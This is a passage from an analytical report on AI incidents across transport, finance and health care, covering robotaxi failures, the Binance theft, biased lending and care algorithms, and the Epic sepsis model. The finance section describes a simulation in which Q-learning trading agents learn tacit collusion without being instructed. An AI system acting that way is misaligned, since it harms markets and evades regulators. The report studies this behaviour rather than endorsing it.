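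The OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi Impedes Emergency Response and Is Shot at During Austin Shootings* (2026) emphasises the disruption to emergency services, which supports (d), probably the better choice. Under (d), however, if a victim had died because of the delay, the death would be level 3 but, oddly, would not count in the transport tally. A planner who protected only the car's passengers and the people in its path would have missed such a death. Potts and colleagues found a similar blind spot for handovers between health-care organisations.

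Similar incidents have happened outside Austin. DeLatte (2026), in *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion*, reports that a deputy constable had to climb into an empty Waymo and drive it out of the way of emergency crews after a fatal gas explosion. In July, the head of NHTSA wrote to developers about "a clear pattern" of driverless cars blocking ambulances and driving into emergency scenes, and rejected the excuse that such scenes are rare "edge cases" (NHTSA, 2026).

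### When a person is supposed to be watching

Most cars with AI still have a driver. Driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's Autopilot steer, accelerate and brake, but the driver must watch the road and take over when necessary. Uber's operator in Tempe had much the same job.

In April 2024, NHTSA closed an investigation of Autopilot after identifying at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers appeared to have misused the system in foreseeable ways. Each crash is level 3, and each goes under (a) because a driver counts as an insider.

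Manufacturers have had to report serious driver-assistance crashes to NHTSA since 2021, but the reports can't be used to determine which system is safest because they don't include the number of miles driven with each system on. Some cars also transmit crash data automatically, so their makers learn of crashes other companies never hear about. Tesla's large share of the reports is partly due to this automatic transmission and to the number of its cars on the road.

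It is sometimes unclear whether an AI system was involved in a crash. Atherton's roundup for May to July 2026 includes a fatal crash into a Texas home, in which the driver of a Tesla reportedly said that driver assistance was on. If it was off, the crash was not an AI incident.

In the cases described here, the deaths happened where a human was supposed to be the last safeguard, so a planner shouldn't count on a bored supervisor to prevent crashes. These cases don't show that removing the human makes driving safer, since driver-assistance systems cover far more miles than driverless taxis.

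### Counts and rates

Austin has recorded 230 problems with self-driving cars since 2023, including near misses and blocked traffic. In 2024, the city recorded two crashes involving a self-driving car, while the surrounding county had 15,872 crashes. These counts don't allow a fair comparison with human drivers, because self-driving cars covered a tiny share of the miles and nobody keeps a similar list of every time a human driver blocks a street.

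Crashes per mile are more useful. Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

In these comparisons, Waymo divides its crashes by its miles and compares the result with an estimated rate for human drivers in the same areas. The estimate comes mostly from police records, adjusted for unreported crashes. The adjustment matters because Waymo has to report minor crashes that human drivers often settle between themselves. If Waymo's estimate of the human rate were twice the true rate, the reduction would be 64% instead of 82%. That is still a large improvement, so it would take a much larger error to reverse the conclusion.

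The closest thing to an outside check is a 2024 study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. It found that Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers. Insurance claims don't depend on police reports, so they are a useful second source. But Waymo's staff helped write the study, and it covers less than a tenth of the later mileage.

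Deaths are harder to compare because so few are expected. About 1.2 people die per 100 million miles driven on American roads, so human drivers would be expected to have about three deaths in 270 million miles. Adie Tomer of the Brookings Institution told The Texas Tribune that the fatality rate of self-driving cars is already much lower than that of human drivers. That may be true, but one bad crash could change the result.

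An injury rate also leaves out harm that happens without a collision. Waymo's cars could block ambulances and still have an excellent safety record, because crash statistics don't include delayed ambulances. An average over all roads could also hide a problem on freeways, where the cars entered closed lanes.

### Why transport fits the claim almost by definition

A vehicle's AI does little except drive, so nearly all its failures are failures of driving. Atherton's roundup has at least nine entries about robotaxis, including two Zoox cars in the United States and a Hellobike car that hit two pedestrians in China. All nine happened on the road. If they were the whole record, the core function's share of all incidents would be 100%, and so would its share of severe ones:

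lift = 1.00 ÷ 1.00 = 1

The transport cases cannot support the claim, because the lift would be 1 whichever of the nine were severe. Every severe case in this section fits the claim, but exposure alone would predict that.

The claim could still be wrong for road transport, because robotaxi companies also dispatch cars, set fares and store customers' data, and a large enough theft of those data would be rated as worse than a road death. None of the cases here is of that kind, but they are a handful of well-known crashes, which are unlikely to include one.

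How incidents are counted is also a matter of convention. Atherton lists cars entering closed freeway lanes in Arizona and California as one incident, while NHTSA's recall report describes 13 cars doing so on three dates. Counting these separately would change the total but not the lift.

Dividing the core function into smaller tasks is more informative. In Tempe, the system failed to predict where a person was going. In San Francisco, it failed to recognise what had happened in a collision. In San Antonio, it detected the danger but responded badly. Better sensors might have helped in San Francisco, but probably not in Tempe or San Antonio.

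### What each method would have flagged

| Case | Code | Level | Closest prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe | (a) | 3 | Function-based |
| Cruise, San Francisco | (a) | 2 | Function-based |
| Waymo, flooded road | (a) | 1 to 2, depending on the damage to the car | Function-based, in part |
| Waymo, closed freeway lanes | (a) | 1 | Function-based, in part |
| Waymo, school buses | (a) | 1 | Function-based, in part |
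| Waymo, Austin ambulance | (d), possibly (a) | 1 | Neither |
| Fatal Autopilot crashes | (a) | 3 each | Function-based |

The function-based method does well here, mostly because it starts with the obvious. Its specific prediction about a person in the road covers Tempe and much of the Cruise crash. To predict the flood and closed-lane failures, an analyst would need the method's full list of failure conditions, where "the car keeps moving when it should stop" would be near the top. The analyst would then have to check the barriers. In Tempe, this would have revealed that Uber had switched off Volvo's emergency braking and was relying on one person's attention.

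The clearest failure this analysis missed is a car blocking an ambulance. An analyst who starts from the function of transport thinks about the people the car carries or might hit. Starting from the emergency services would have worked better, because an ambulance that cannot get through is an obvious way for them to fail.

The capability-based method predicted attacks on a fleet's software, but no such attacks occurred in these cases. The method would be quite different for a car than for a general-purpose model, because the relevant capability is driving, and a test of what the system can do also tests whether it performs its function. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers* says the agency has started work on performance standards for automated vehicles. Testing against a standard that included flooded roads, cones and flashing lights could have revealed several of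 Waymo's problems before the cars carried passengers.

The attack scenario is still useful because the same defense helps against ordinary software faults. Seven Waymos entered closed lanes in the Bay Area on a single day, without any hacking, because they all ran the same software. A company that can quickly take its whole fleet off the freeway is better protected against both a bad update and a malicious one.

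## Finance: holding and moving money and granting credit

For finance, the function-based method predicts that AI will move money without the owner's consent, or misjudge credit, many times before anyone checks. The capability-based method predicts break-ins at many firms at once. Thieves took billions of dollars in 2026, but AI played a small part in the largest theft. The AI systems that financial firms use have caused much less recorded damage, perhaps because their mistakes are harder to see.

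### A video call in Hong Kong

In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message, seemingly from the firm's chief financial officer in the UK, about a "confidential transaction". The employee was suspicious at first, Fortune (2024) reports, but put the doubts aside after a video call with the officer and several colleagues. Everyone else on the call was fake. The employee made 15 transfers totaling $25.6 million to five Hong Kong bank accounts, and discovered the fraud only after raising the matter with headquarters, according to Dezeen.

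The fraudsters needed AI only for the call. According to police, the gang found video and audio of the executives on YouTube and used deepfake technology to copy their voices (Hong Kong Free Press, 2024). The rest was ordinary payment fraud, which can be very profitable without AI. Between 2013 and 2015, a Lithuanian man, Evaldas Rimasauskas, used forged invoices and emails to take more than $120 million from Google and Facebook, almost five times what Arup lost. However, the Arup employee might have refused to pay without the deepfake.

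The evidence that AI was involved is fairly good. According to Tech Monitor, Arup confirmed that "fake voices and images were used" and said nobody had broken into its internal systems. However, the AI Incident Database entry that contains *Hong Kong firm loses over $25mn after employee’s video call* (2024) still includes the word "alleged" in its title to describe the deepfake scam.

It is less obvious which function failed. I would choose (b), because an authorisation obtained by deception is hardly the owner's consent, and the fraudsters were attacking the movement of money. A strict coder would choose (d), because the earlier payment example defined moving money as carrying out the payments that account holders have authorised, and no others. Arup's employee did authorise these payments, so the banks did what they were supposed to do. For Arup, paying bills is a supporting function, so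 a plan that protected only its engineering work would not have covered this loss.

### What victims tell the FBI

Most AI-enabled frauds are much smaller. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center linked more than 22,000 complaints to AI in its report for 2025, with losses of about $893 million. That was about 4% of the nearly $21 billion in reported losses from all internet crime that year. The average loss per AI-linked complaint was about $40,000, which is level 2 on the MIT FutureTech scale.

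Investment scams accounted for most of the money lost. Typically, a fake video of a celebrity or financial expert leads people to a website where their savings seem to grow, but they can't withdraw them. Other fraudsters clone a relative's voice and ask for urgent help. Victims usually send the money themselves, which raises the same coding problem as the Arup case.

The FBI's figures depend on what victims noticed and chose to report, and nobody investigates every complaint. Someone who recognises a fake video afterwards may mention AI, but someone whose scammer used a chatbot to write fluent messages will probably never find out. Other victims may blame AI for a scam that a person carried out without it. The true share could be well above 4% or somewhat below it.

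### The theft from Binance

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blames a North Korean group called TraderTraitor, while North Korea denies any role. Muncaster (2026), in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*, gives the order of events from the company's own investigation:

| Date | What the attackers did | Did it need AI? |
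|---|---|---|
| June | Tricked a wallet engineer into installing a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program that installs other software | No |
| September | Posed as recruiters and gave a second engineer a coding test that contained malware | No |
| 20 October | Used the second engineer's computer and an internal Binance AI tool to take over two more engineers' machines | They used AI, but may not have needed it |
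| 29 October, 17:15 to 19:56 | Used stolen credentials to run a malicious script on Binance's systems | No |
| 29 October, from 20:05 | Sent cryptocurrency from Binance's wallets to their own addresses | No |

Attackers also used AI as bait in June. The engineer clicked on a malicious advertisement while looking for a popular AI coding tool, according to Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*. Binance noticed the infection, replaced the computer and changed the passwords. But the attackers had already learned who worked on the wallets.

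The attackers do not seem to have stolen the private keys, the secret codes that control cryptocurrency. Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published the day after the theft, reported no evidence of a key leak. Instead, the attackers got into the software that signs withdrawals and made it approve theirs. They could do this because one of the computers they had taken over had permission to install programs on Binance's servers.

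Ori Segal, who runs the security firm Cybore, argues that only the AI tool was new in the attack. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Segal lists a poisoned software installer, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad permission, and says "None of it required a model". Security experts had spent years asking what hackers could do with AI, but had given much less thought to hackers using the AI their victims had already installed.

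The attackers may have used AI, though Segal is right that people could have done all of this without it. Constantin (2026), in *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft*, reports that security experts believe such groups use AI to research targets and win their trust, but no investigator has confirmed that this happened in this theft. The fake recruiter also shared a social media account full of personal photos and videos, which Landymore suggests could have been AI-made.

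Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, describes the second interview as a video call with a supposed chief executive, but Landymore says it took place over text. The difference matters because a video call might have involved a deepfake, which nobody needs to impersonate a chief executive in a text chat.

The internal tool's role is also unclear. The attackers may have needed only its permission to run commands on colleagues' computers, in which case any administrative program with the same access would have worked as well. Or they may have used the tool's abilities to find a way in. Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls, which fits either explanation.

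This uncertainty affects how to classify the largest loss in this section. The convention is to code the task the AI was doing. During the attack, the tool was helping outsiders reach the wallets, which suggests (b). But its normal job was to assist staff, and a coder who went by that would choose (c), which would make the theft evidence against the claim about core functions. The best choice is (b), because the attackers were using the tool for their own purposes. A sceptic could also exclude the case until someone shows that the tool made a difference.

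### When the alarm doesn't help

Binance's failure was an exception to the function-based method's prediction that the worst failures would be silent. The company noticed the first transfers, which moved almost $400 million, and began to investigate, according to *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026). Another $1.4 billion in bitcoin then left, followed by many more transfers, so about $5.9 billion of the $6.34 billion total went after the first batch. Binance said it lost valuable time because it had no ready procedure for revoking access and had to work one out during the attack.

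In the earlier payment example, a bad payment with a warning did almost no damage because the bank recalled it within minutes. Nobody can recall a cryptocurrency transfer that way. Binance had to persuade other platforms to freeze what they could, and by 3 November about $2.85 billion had been frozen or intercepted. Even if all of that comes back, the remaining $3.5 billion is still level 4. Binance has promised to cover its customers' losses, which would shift the harm to Binance without reducing it.

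An analyst who applied the table of failure conditions to an exchange would therefore also need to ask whether staff can act on each warning before the money moves.

### Automated lending

Lenders' own AI systems can also fail at granting credit, and these failures are usually hard to notice. In July 2025, the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, which makes and refinances student loans. The state alleged that Earnest's AI underwriting disadvantaged Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants.

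The model's inputs included the average loan default rate among former students of the applicant's college, so two people with the same income and credit history could get different decisions because of other students' defaults. According to the state, this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. The state also alleged that Earnest had failed to test its models for unequal effects, and that it automatically rejected applicants who lacked at least a green card, a simple rule that needs no AI.

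The case falls under (a), since granting credit is part of the function defined at the start. Earnest settled without admitting that it broke the law, so no court has ruled on the facts. The $2.5 million is a poor measure of harm because it is what the company agreed to pay rather than what applicants lost. Levels 1 to 2 for violations of rights seem about right, though a coder would need to know how many people the model affected.

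Small errors in lending can add up unnoticed. Suppose a model overcharges 5,000 borrowers by half a percentage point on loans of $40,000 each (invented numbers). Each borrower pays an extra $200 a year, which few would question, but together they lose $1 million a year, which is already level 3.

*Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse, Stanton and colleagues, 2022) estimates that Black and Latino mortgage borrowers in the US together pay over $450 million a year more than comparable borrowers. The gaps at online lenders, which automate most of the process, were similar to those at other lenders for some loans and smaller for others, so automation did not create this harm and may have reduced it. No incident database would record the harm as one event, because the estimate covers a whole market over many years.

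### Trading algorithms that learn to collude

Trading algorithms could also do damage that nobody notices. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), by Winston Wei Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji, simulates a market in which several AI traders each receive information about an asset's true value. When the traders compete, they place large orders, which quickly move the price to that value and shrink their profits. They all earn more if they all place smaller orders, because the price then moves less. Human traders who agreed to do this would break the law in many countries.

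Nobody told the algorithms to cooperate, and they could not communicate. They used a simple form of reinforcement learning called Q-learning, in which a program keeps an estimate of how profitable each action is in each situation. After every trade, it updates the estimate:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit now + discounted value of the best next action)

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, determines how much weight the latest result gets. Dou and colleagues found that the algorithms earned profits above the competitive level in two different ways.

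In markets with little random noise, the algorithms learned a strategy that worked like a threat. They traded cautiously as long as prices suggested that the others were doing the same. If a price move suggested that someone had placed a large order, they all traded aggressively for a while, which made cheating unprofitable. Economists have long known that human cartels can work this way.

In noisier markets, the algorithms colluded because they learned badly. Suppose a large order earns $10 on average and a small one $6, but a run of bad luck pushes the estimate for large orders down to $5. The algorithm switches to small orders and almost never tries a large one again, so it never discovers its mistake. Good luck does not have the same lasting effect. If the estimate had risen to $15, the algorithm would have kept placing large orders and soon learned the truth. When all the algorithms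 share this bias, they all trade too cautiously, and they all profit from it. (The dollar figures are invented.)

The second mechanism is difficult for regulators because it involves no threat or agreement for them to find. Better algorithms might not prevent collusion, since they could be better at the first mechanism. But these results come from a simulation with a few simple traders, while real markets have many more participants, changing conditions and traders who would try to exploit anyone who held back. The simulation shows that such collusion is possible, but not how often it happens or what it costs.

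Defining finance as holding and moving money and granting credit leaves out setting prices, which is arguably the main purpose of a stock market. Under this definition, real collusion between trading algorithms would not count as a failure of finance's core function.

### Knight Capital, 2012

Accounts of AI risk in finance often mention Knight Capital, an American trading firm that lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. The firm's automated trading software followed rules that people had written and did not use machine learning.

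According to an October 2013 order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, a technician installed new code on seven of Knight's eight order-routing servers but missed the eighth. The new code reused a switch that had once activated a program called Power Peg, which was still on the eighth server. When customers' orders arrived, that server started Power Peg, which kept buying and selling because a change made years earlier had disconnected the function that detected when an order was complete. It made more than four million trades in response to 212 customer orders.

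Knight also had warnings before the market opened. Its systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. While looking for the cause, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, and those servers then began to malfunction in the same way.

The Knight loss closely matches the function-based prediction, but it involved no AI and should not be counted as an AI incident. It is still a useful comparison. If ordinary software can lose $460 million through one incomplete installation, a loss of that size from an AI trading system would be weak evidence about AI in particular.

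### What explains the largest losses?

| Case | Amount | AI's part | Code | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binance | $6.3 billion stolen | One step, contribution unclear | (b), possibly (c) | 4 |
| Knight Capital | $460 million lost | None | Not an AI incident | 4 |
| Arup | $25.6 million stolen | Fake video call | (b), possibly (d) | 3 |
| Average AI-linked complaint to the FBI | $40,000 lost | As victims reported it | (b), possibly (d) | 2 |
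| Earnest | $2.5 million settlement | Assessed applicants | (a) | 1 to 2 |

In this small group, the largest losses with any AI involvement came from outsiders attacking a core function. The Binance theft was about seven times the total AI-linked losses reported to the FBI for 2025. But these cases were chosen because they are famous, and thefts attract more attention than the overcharging of borrowers, so thefts may be overrepresented here.

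In 2021, the property company Zillow closed a business that bought and resold homes based partly on algorithms' price predictions. It wrote down the value of its homes by $304 million in a single quarter, with no attacker involved. Buying houses is not part of finance's core function as defined here, so the case would go under (d). People at Zillow also made some of the pricing decisions, but the case suggests that errors in a company's own model can lead to losses as large as those from a serious theft.

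The institutions' role in holding and moving money explains the size of the thefts better than the attackers' use of AI does. Taking over a newspaper's website, for example, would not let a hacker withdraw $6 billion. The biggest thefts also did not involve the most AI, as they should have if AI capability were the main influence. Rimasauskas used forged paperwork to steal more than Arup's attackers did. In February 2025, hackers whom the FBI also identified as TraderTraitor stole about $1.5 billion from Bybit, another exchange, with no known use of AI. Greig mentions another theft, of $290 million from the Drift platform in 2026, which again involved fake companies.

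This supports the claim less than it seems to, because thieves stole from places that keep money long before AI. A leak of millions of bank customers' records would have been a fairer test, since it could be just as severe even if no money was stolen. The function also doesn't explain why the hackers succeeded at Binance and not at the many banks that hold more money. That depended on who could reach the money. At Binance, a permission on one engineer's computer led to the wallets, and nobody could reverse the transfers.

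Neither method would have led directly to the weak point at Binance. An analyst who starts from an institution's functions looks for AI that handles payments and could easily overlook an engineer's assistant. A laboratory testing the underlying model would have learned little about the access Binance gave it. System-theoretic process analysis comes closest, because its diagram shows who can give commands to the signing software. An analyst who traced those lines of control back far enough would have reached the engineers' laptops, and then the AI tool that had access to them.

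### Why so few cases are public

The small number of finance entries in incident databases is a poor guide to how often AI fails in finance, because firms have good reasons to keep failures quiet. Hong Kong police announced the deepfake theft in February 2024 without naming the company, and the public learned only in May that it was Arup. Banks often compensate customers privately, and settlements may forbid both sides from discussing them. In the US, bank examiners' findings are mostly confidential by law.

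Employees may also stay silent. Segal points out that an engineer who reports a suspected fake job interview has to admit to looking for another job on a company laptop. Segal has no evidence that anyone at Binance stayed silent for this reason, but thinks companies should promise in advance not to punish people who come forward.

People who were wrongly refused credit never see how the lender treated anyone else. Earnest's applicants could not have discovered the pattern by comparing their letters, so finding it took an official with the power to demand the company's records.

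Where data are missing, people tend to rely on forecasts. Roberts (2026), in *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*, predicts that AI will soon "turbocharge" such thefts. The consultancy Deloitte has projected that generative AI could push American fraud losses to $40 billion by 2027, a figure that people sometimes cite as if it were a measurement. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that trading models might learn that market stress is profitable and act in ways that make it more likely. No public case of this is known. Outsiders who could see only prices would find it hard to tell such a case from ordinary panic selling.

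## Health care: diagnosing and treating patients

Health care leaves a better public record than finance. University hospitals publish tests of the AI tools they use, and American manufacturers must report device malfunctions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Health care is also a fairer test of the claim than transport, because a failure in a supporting function can do as much damage as one in the core function. In February 2024, criminals broke into Change Healthcare, a UnitedHealth subsidiary that processes medical bills, and took data on about 190 million people, by the company's estimate. That theft is level 4 on the MIT FutureTech scale. Nobody has shown that the thieves used AI, but an AI failure in billing could plausibly be as bad.

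The function-based method predicts that AI will miss a disease or recommend the wrong treatment, and that the clinician will accept the error. The capability-based method predicts that attackers will shut down hospital systems or steal patients' records.

### A sepsis alarm that missed most cases

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, which makes electronic records software for hospitals, released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and alerts staff if the estimate is high. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it before outside researchers had tested it properly.

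In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published a test covering 38,455 stays at their own hospital. They counted an alert whenever the score reached 6.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and in 88% of the hospital stays with an alert, the patient did not have sepsis. Staff who get that many false alarms may start to ignore the real ones. The model scored a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than one without it 63% of the time (an area under the curve of 0.63), compared with 50% for random guessing.

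Doctors also look for sepsis themselves, so they may have caught cases the model missed. For the same reason, many of the model's correct alerts added little. Only 183 of the 843 concerned patients who had not received antibiotics in time. The study measured the model's accuracy and did not trace any death or injury to it.

Epic had reported better results. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the Michigan researchers said the company's analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis differently, using billing codes. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites areas under the curve at other hospitals ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

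Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital can adjust using its own patients' records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. The area under the curve was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same visits. Wong and colleagues suspect that the old version did badly in part because it used antibiotic orders to predict sepsis, even though doctors who order antibiotics already suspect an infection.

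The new version still raises many false alarms. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, only 13 to 26% of flagged patients developed sepsis. Staff would have to respond to 21 to 35 alerts to find one case that began in the next 12 hours. The score needed to catch 60% of cases was 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more patients. The model is also unreliable during a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, and 10 to 30% of sepsis cases occurred under those conditions.

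The new version outperformed the old one at every site, though the study did not measure whether it saves lives. More than 100 health-care organisations were still using the old version in August 2025. A missed diagnosis is a failure of the core function, so the case goes under (a), but nobody has measured enough harm to assign it a level.

### Predicting cost instead of need

Some hospitals offer their sickest patients extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Because places are limited, they use algorithms to choose who gets one. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied one such algorithm using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The algorithm did not use race, but it still put Black patients at a disadvantage:

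1. The hospital wants to find the patients with the greatest health needs.
2. No single number measures need, so the algorithm predicts each patient's medical costs for the next year from the previous year's insurance claims.
3. Black patients cost $1,801 a year less on average than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including trouble getting to appointments, distrust of doctors and discrimination by them.
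4. The algorithm predicts these lower costs correctly, and so gives Black patients lower scores than equally sick white patients.
5. The program automatically selects patients above the 97th percentile, so Black patients have to be sicker to get in.

Suppose two patients have the same illnesses, but care will cost $9,000 for the white patient and $7,199 for the Black patient. If the cut-off is $8,000, only the white patient gets the extra help. (The $1,801 difference is real, but the other figures are invented.) At the hospital's actual cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

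A common test of fairness is whether a score means the same thing for both groups:

average outcome for Black patients with score R = average outcome for white patients with score R

The algorithm roughly passed this test for cost but failed it for health. In the top 5% of scores, average costs were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. A developer who checked only the cost predictions would have found almost nothing wrong.

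To estimate the effect, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it until the two groups were equally healthy at the cut-off. This raised the share of Black patients among those automatically selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also trained three similar models on the same data, one each to predict total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost and 26.7% when it predicted chronic conditions.

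Doctors helped decide who joined the program, but they barely corrected the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, and the gap between the two figures could easily be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions would have made it 29.2%.

The algorithm helped decide who got more treatment, so the case goes under (a). A coder could choose (c) because the program was also meant to save money. The severity is even less certain because the study did not track whether the patients who missed out became sicker. If unequal access to care counts as a violation of rights, the harm at one hospital with thousands of Black patients might be level 2. But the industry estimated that tools of this kind covered about 200 million Americans a year, and counting the whole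 practice as one incident could make it level 4.

### Nineteen days of rehabilitation

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth, his insurer, paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of further care, until he died. His estate is the lead plaintiff in a lawsuit over nH Predict, a tool that compares a patient with about six million others and estimates how many days of care the patient should need.

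Wendell Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, describes the case in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* (2026). The subsidiary that built the tool, nH Predict, had a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the projected length, and staff who missed it risked discipline. UnitedHealth has said that nH Predict is only a guide and does not determine what the company pays for.

The plaintiffs in the lawsuit allege that about 90% of appealed denials were overturned, and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. The 90% figure is often quoted as the tool's error rate, but it covers only the denials that were appealed. Out of 10,000 denials, there would be 20 appeals and 18 reversals. Nobody would have reviewed the other 9,980, so the true error rate could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%. Patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, which would make 90% too high.

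A high reversal rate isn't specific to this tool either. In 2023, private Medicare plans, which cover mostly older Americans, denied 3.2 million requests for care. Patients appealed about 12% of those denials and won more than 80% of the appeals. These figures include decisions that people made without AI.

The case has moved slowly since November 2023. The judge dismissed several claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let the plaintiffs argue that UnitedHealth broke the terms of its own insurance plans, according to Midpage's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2025). In March 2026, the court ordered the company to hand over internal records, including any that show whether it designed the tool to override doctors' judgement, Law360 reports. In May, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*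 (2026) reset the deadlines for gathering evidence and seeking class-action status.

By August, UnitedHealth was seeking to add a new defence, the filed-rate doctrine, which generally stops courts from awarding damages that would alter a price set with a regulator. The *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) objects that the deadline for adding defences had passed more than a year earlier. The court has not ruled on whether nH Predict wrongly cut off anyone's care.

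### Is refusing to pay a failure of care?

If nH Predict's task was deciding what to pay for, the case belongs under (c) and counts against the claim. The surviving legal claims fit this reading because they concern what an insurer promised its customers, not how a doctor treated a patient. Lokken also kept receiving care, so his family's loss was mainly financial.

But estimating how many days of rehabilitation someone needs is close to what a doctor does when planning treatment. Chipman and Graham (2026), in *AI in insurance coverage decisions*, explain that the plaintiffs rely on plan documents saying clinicians would make coverage decisions. If the tool took over that judgement, it was doing clinical work, and (a) would be reasonable. The distinction between payment and care also means little to patients who can't afford to pay, because they may go untreated if the insurer refuses coverage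 beforehand.

The best choice is (c), because the tool's output mattered to UnitedHealth mainly as a guide to how long it should pay. A third possibility is to treat insurance as an institution of its own, with the core function of paying valid claims. The case would then go under (d) for health care, although it would be a core failure for insurers. But the list of functions fixed at the start doesn't include insurance.

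The level depends on how many families were affected. In an invented example, if 100 families each paid $10,000 for care the insurer should have covered, the total would be $1 million, which is already level 3.

### A navigation system for surgeons

The TruDi Navigation System helps surgeons find their way through the sinuses, which are close to the brain and major arteries. In 2021, its seller, Acclarent, announced that the software would use machine learning to identify parts of a patient's anatomy and calculate the shortest safe route between two points.

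Tuoi Tre News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a republished Reuters investigation, found that the FDA had received eight reports of malfunctions or injuries involving a surgical navigation system in the roughly three years before AI was added to it, and at least 100 in the four years after. At least ten people were reportedly injured. Most of the reports alleged that the system misled surgeons about where their instruments were. One surgeon reportedly punctured the base of a patient's skull, and two patients reportedly had strokes after an artery was damaged.

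The two stroke patients are suing. One suit alleges that Acclarent aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the new technology before adding it to the device. Acclarent denies the allegations, and its current owner, Integra LifeSciences, says no credible evidence connects the AI to any injury.

Reports rose from about 3 a year to 25, but the number of operations is not public. If surgeons also used the device nine times as often, the rate per operation would be about the same. The device was a navigation system before it had AI, so a wrong instrument position could come from an older part of it. The same surgeon performed both operations that led to strokes, so technique could have mattered more than software. The FDA warns that these reports can't establish what caused an injury.

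TruDi goes under (a) because guiding a surgeon is core work. Severe injuries without a death are level 2. Atherton lists one of the two strokes as an AI incident, under a title that includes the word "alleged".

### What recalls can show

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found that manufacturers had recalled 60 of 950 AI-enabled devices, some of them more than once, for a total of 182 recalls. Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of these. About 43% of the 182 recalls happened within a year of the FDA clearing the device, roughly twice the rate for all devices cleared in the same way.

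That route to market, called 510(k), requires a manufacturer to show that a device is substantially equivalent to an existing one, and usually doesn't require a trial on patients. Lee and colleagues found that devices with no reported clinical testing had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in 903 devices. Manufacturers had recalled 7.8% of those without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. The gap shrank once Ren and colleagues adjusted for other differences between the devices, and the remaining difference could be due to chance.

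Many recalls probably had nothing to do with AI. Ren and colleagues found that 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware had been recalled, compared with 2.1% of software sold alone. The most commonly reported problems with the recalled devices involved how people used them. Similarly, Reuters counted at least 1,401 FDA reports about devices on the agency's AI list, but only about 115 mentioned software, algorithms or programming.

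Recalls also can't show whether AI does more harm in core functions than in supporting ones. The FDA regulates products that diagnose or treat. Radiology accounts for 78% of the AI devices it has cleared, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*. Nearly every recall therefore concerns the core function, just as nearly every robotaxi incident concerns driving. No regulator keeps a comparable list of failures in AI that handles bills or coverage. UnitedHealth's tool, for example, became widely known through journalists and a lawsuit.

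### Asking a chatbot

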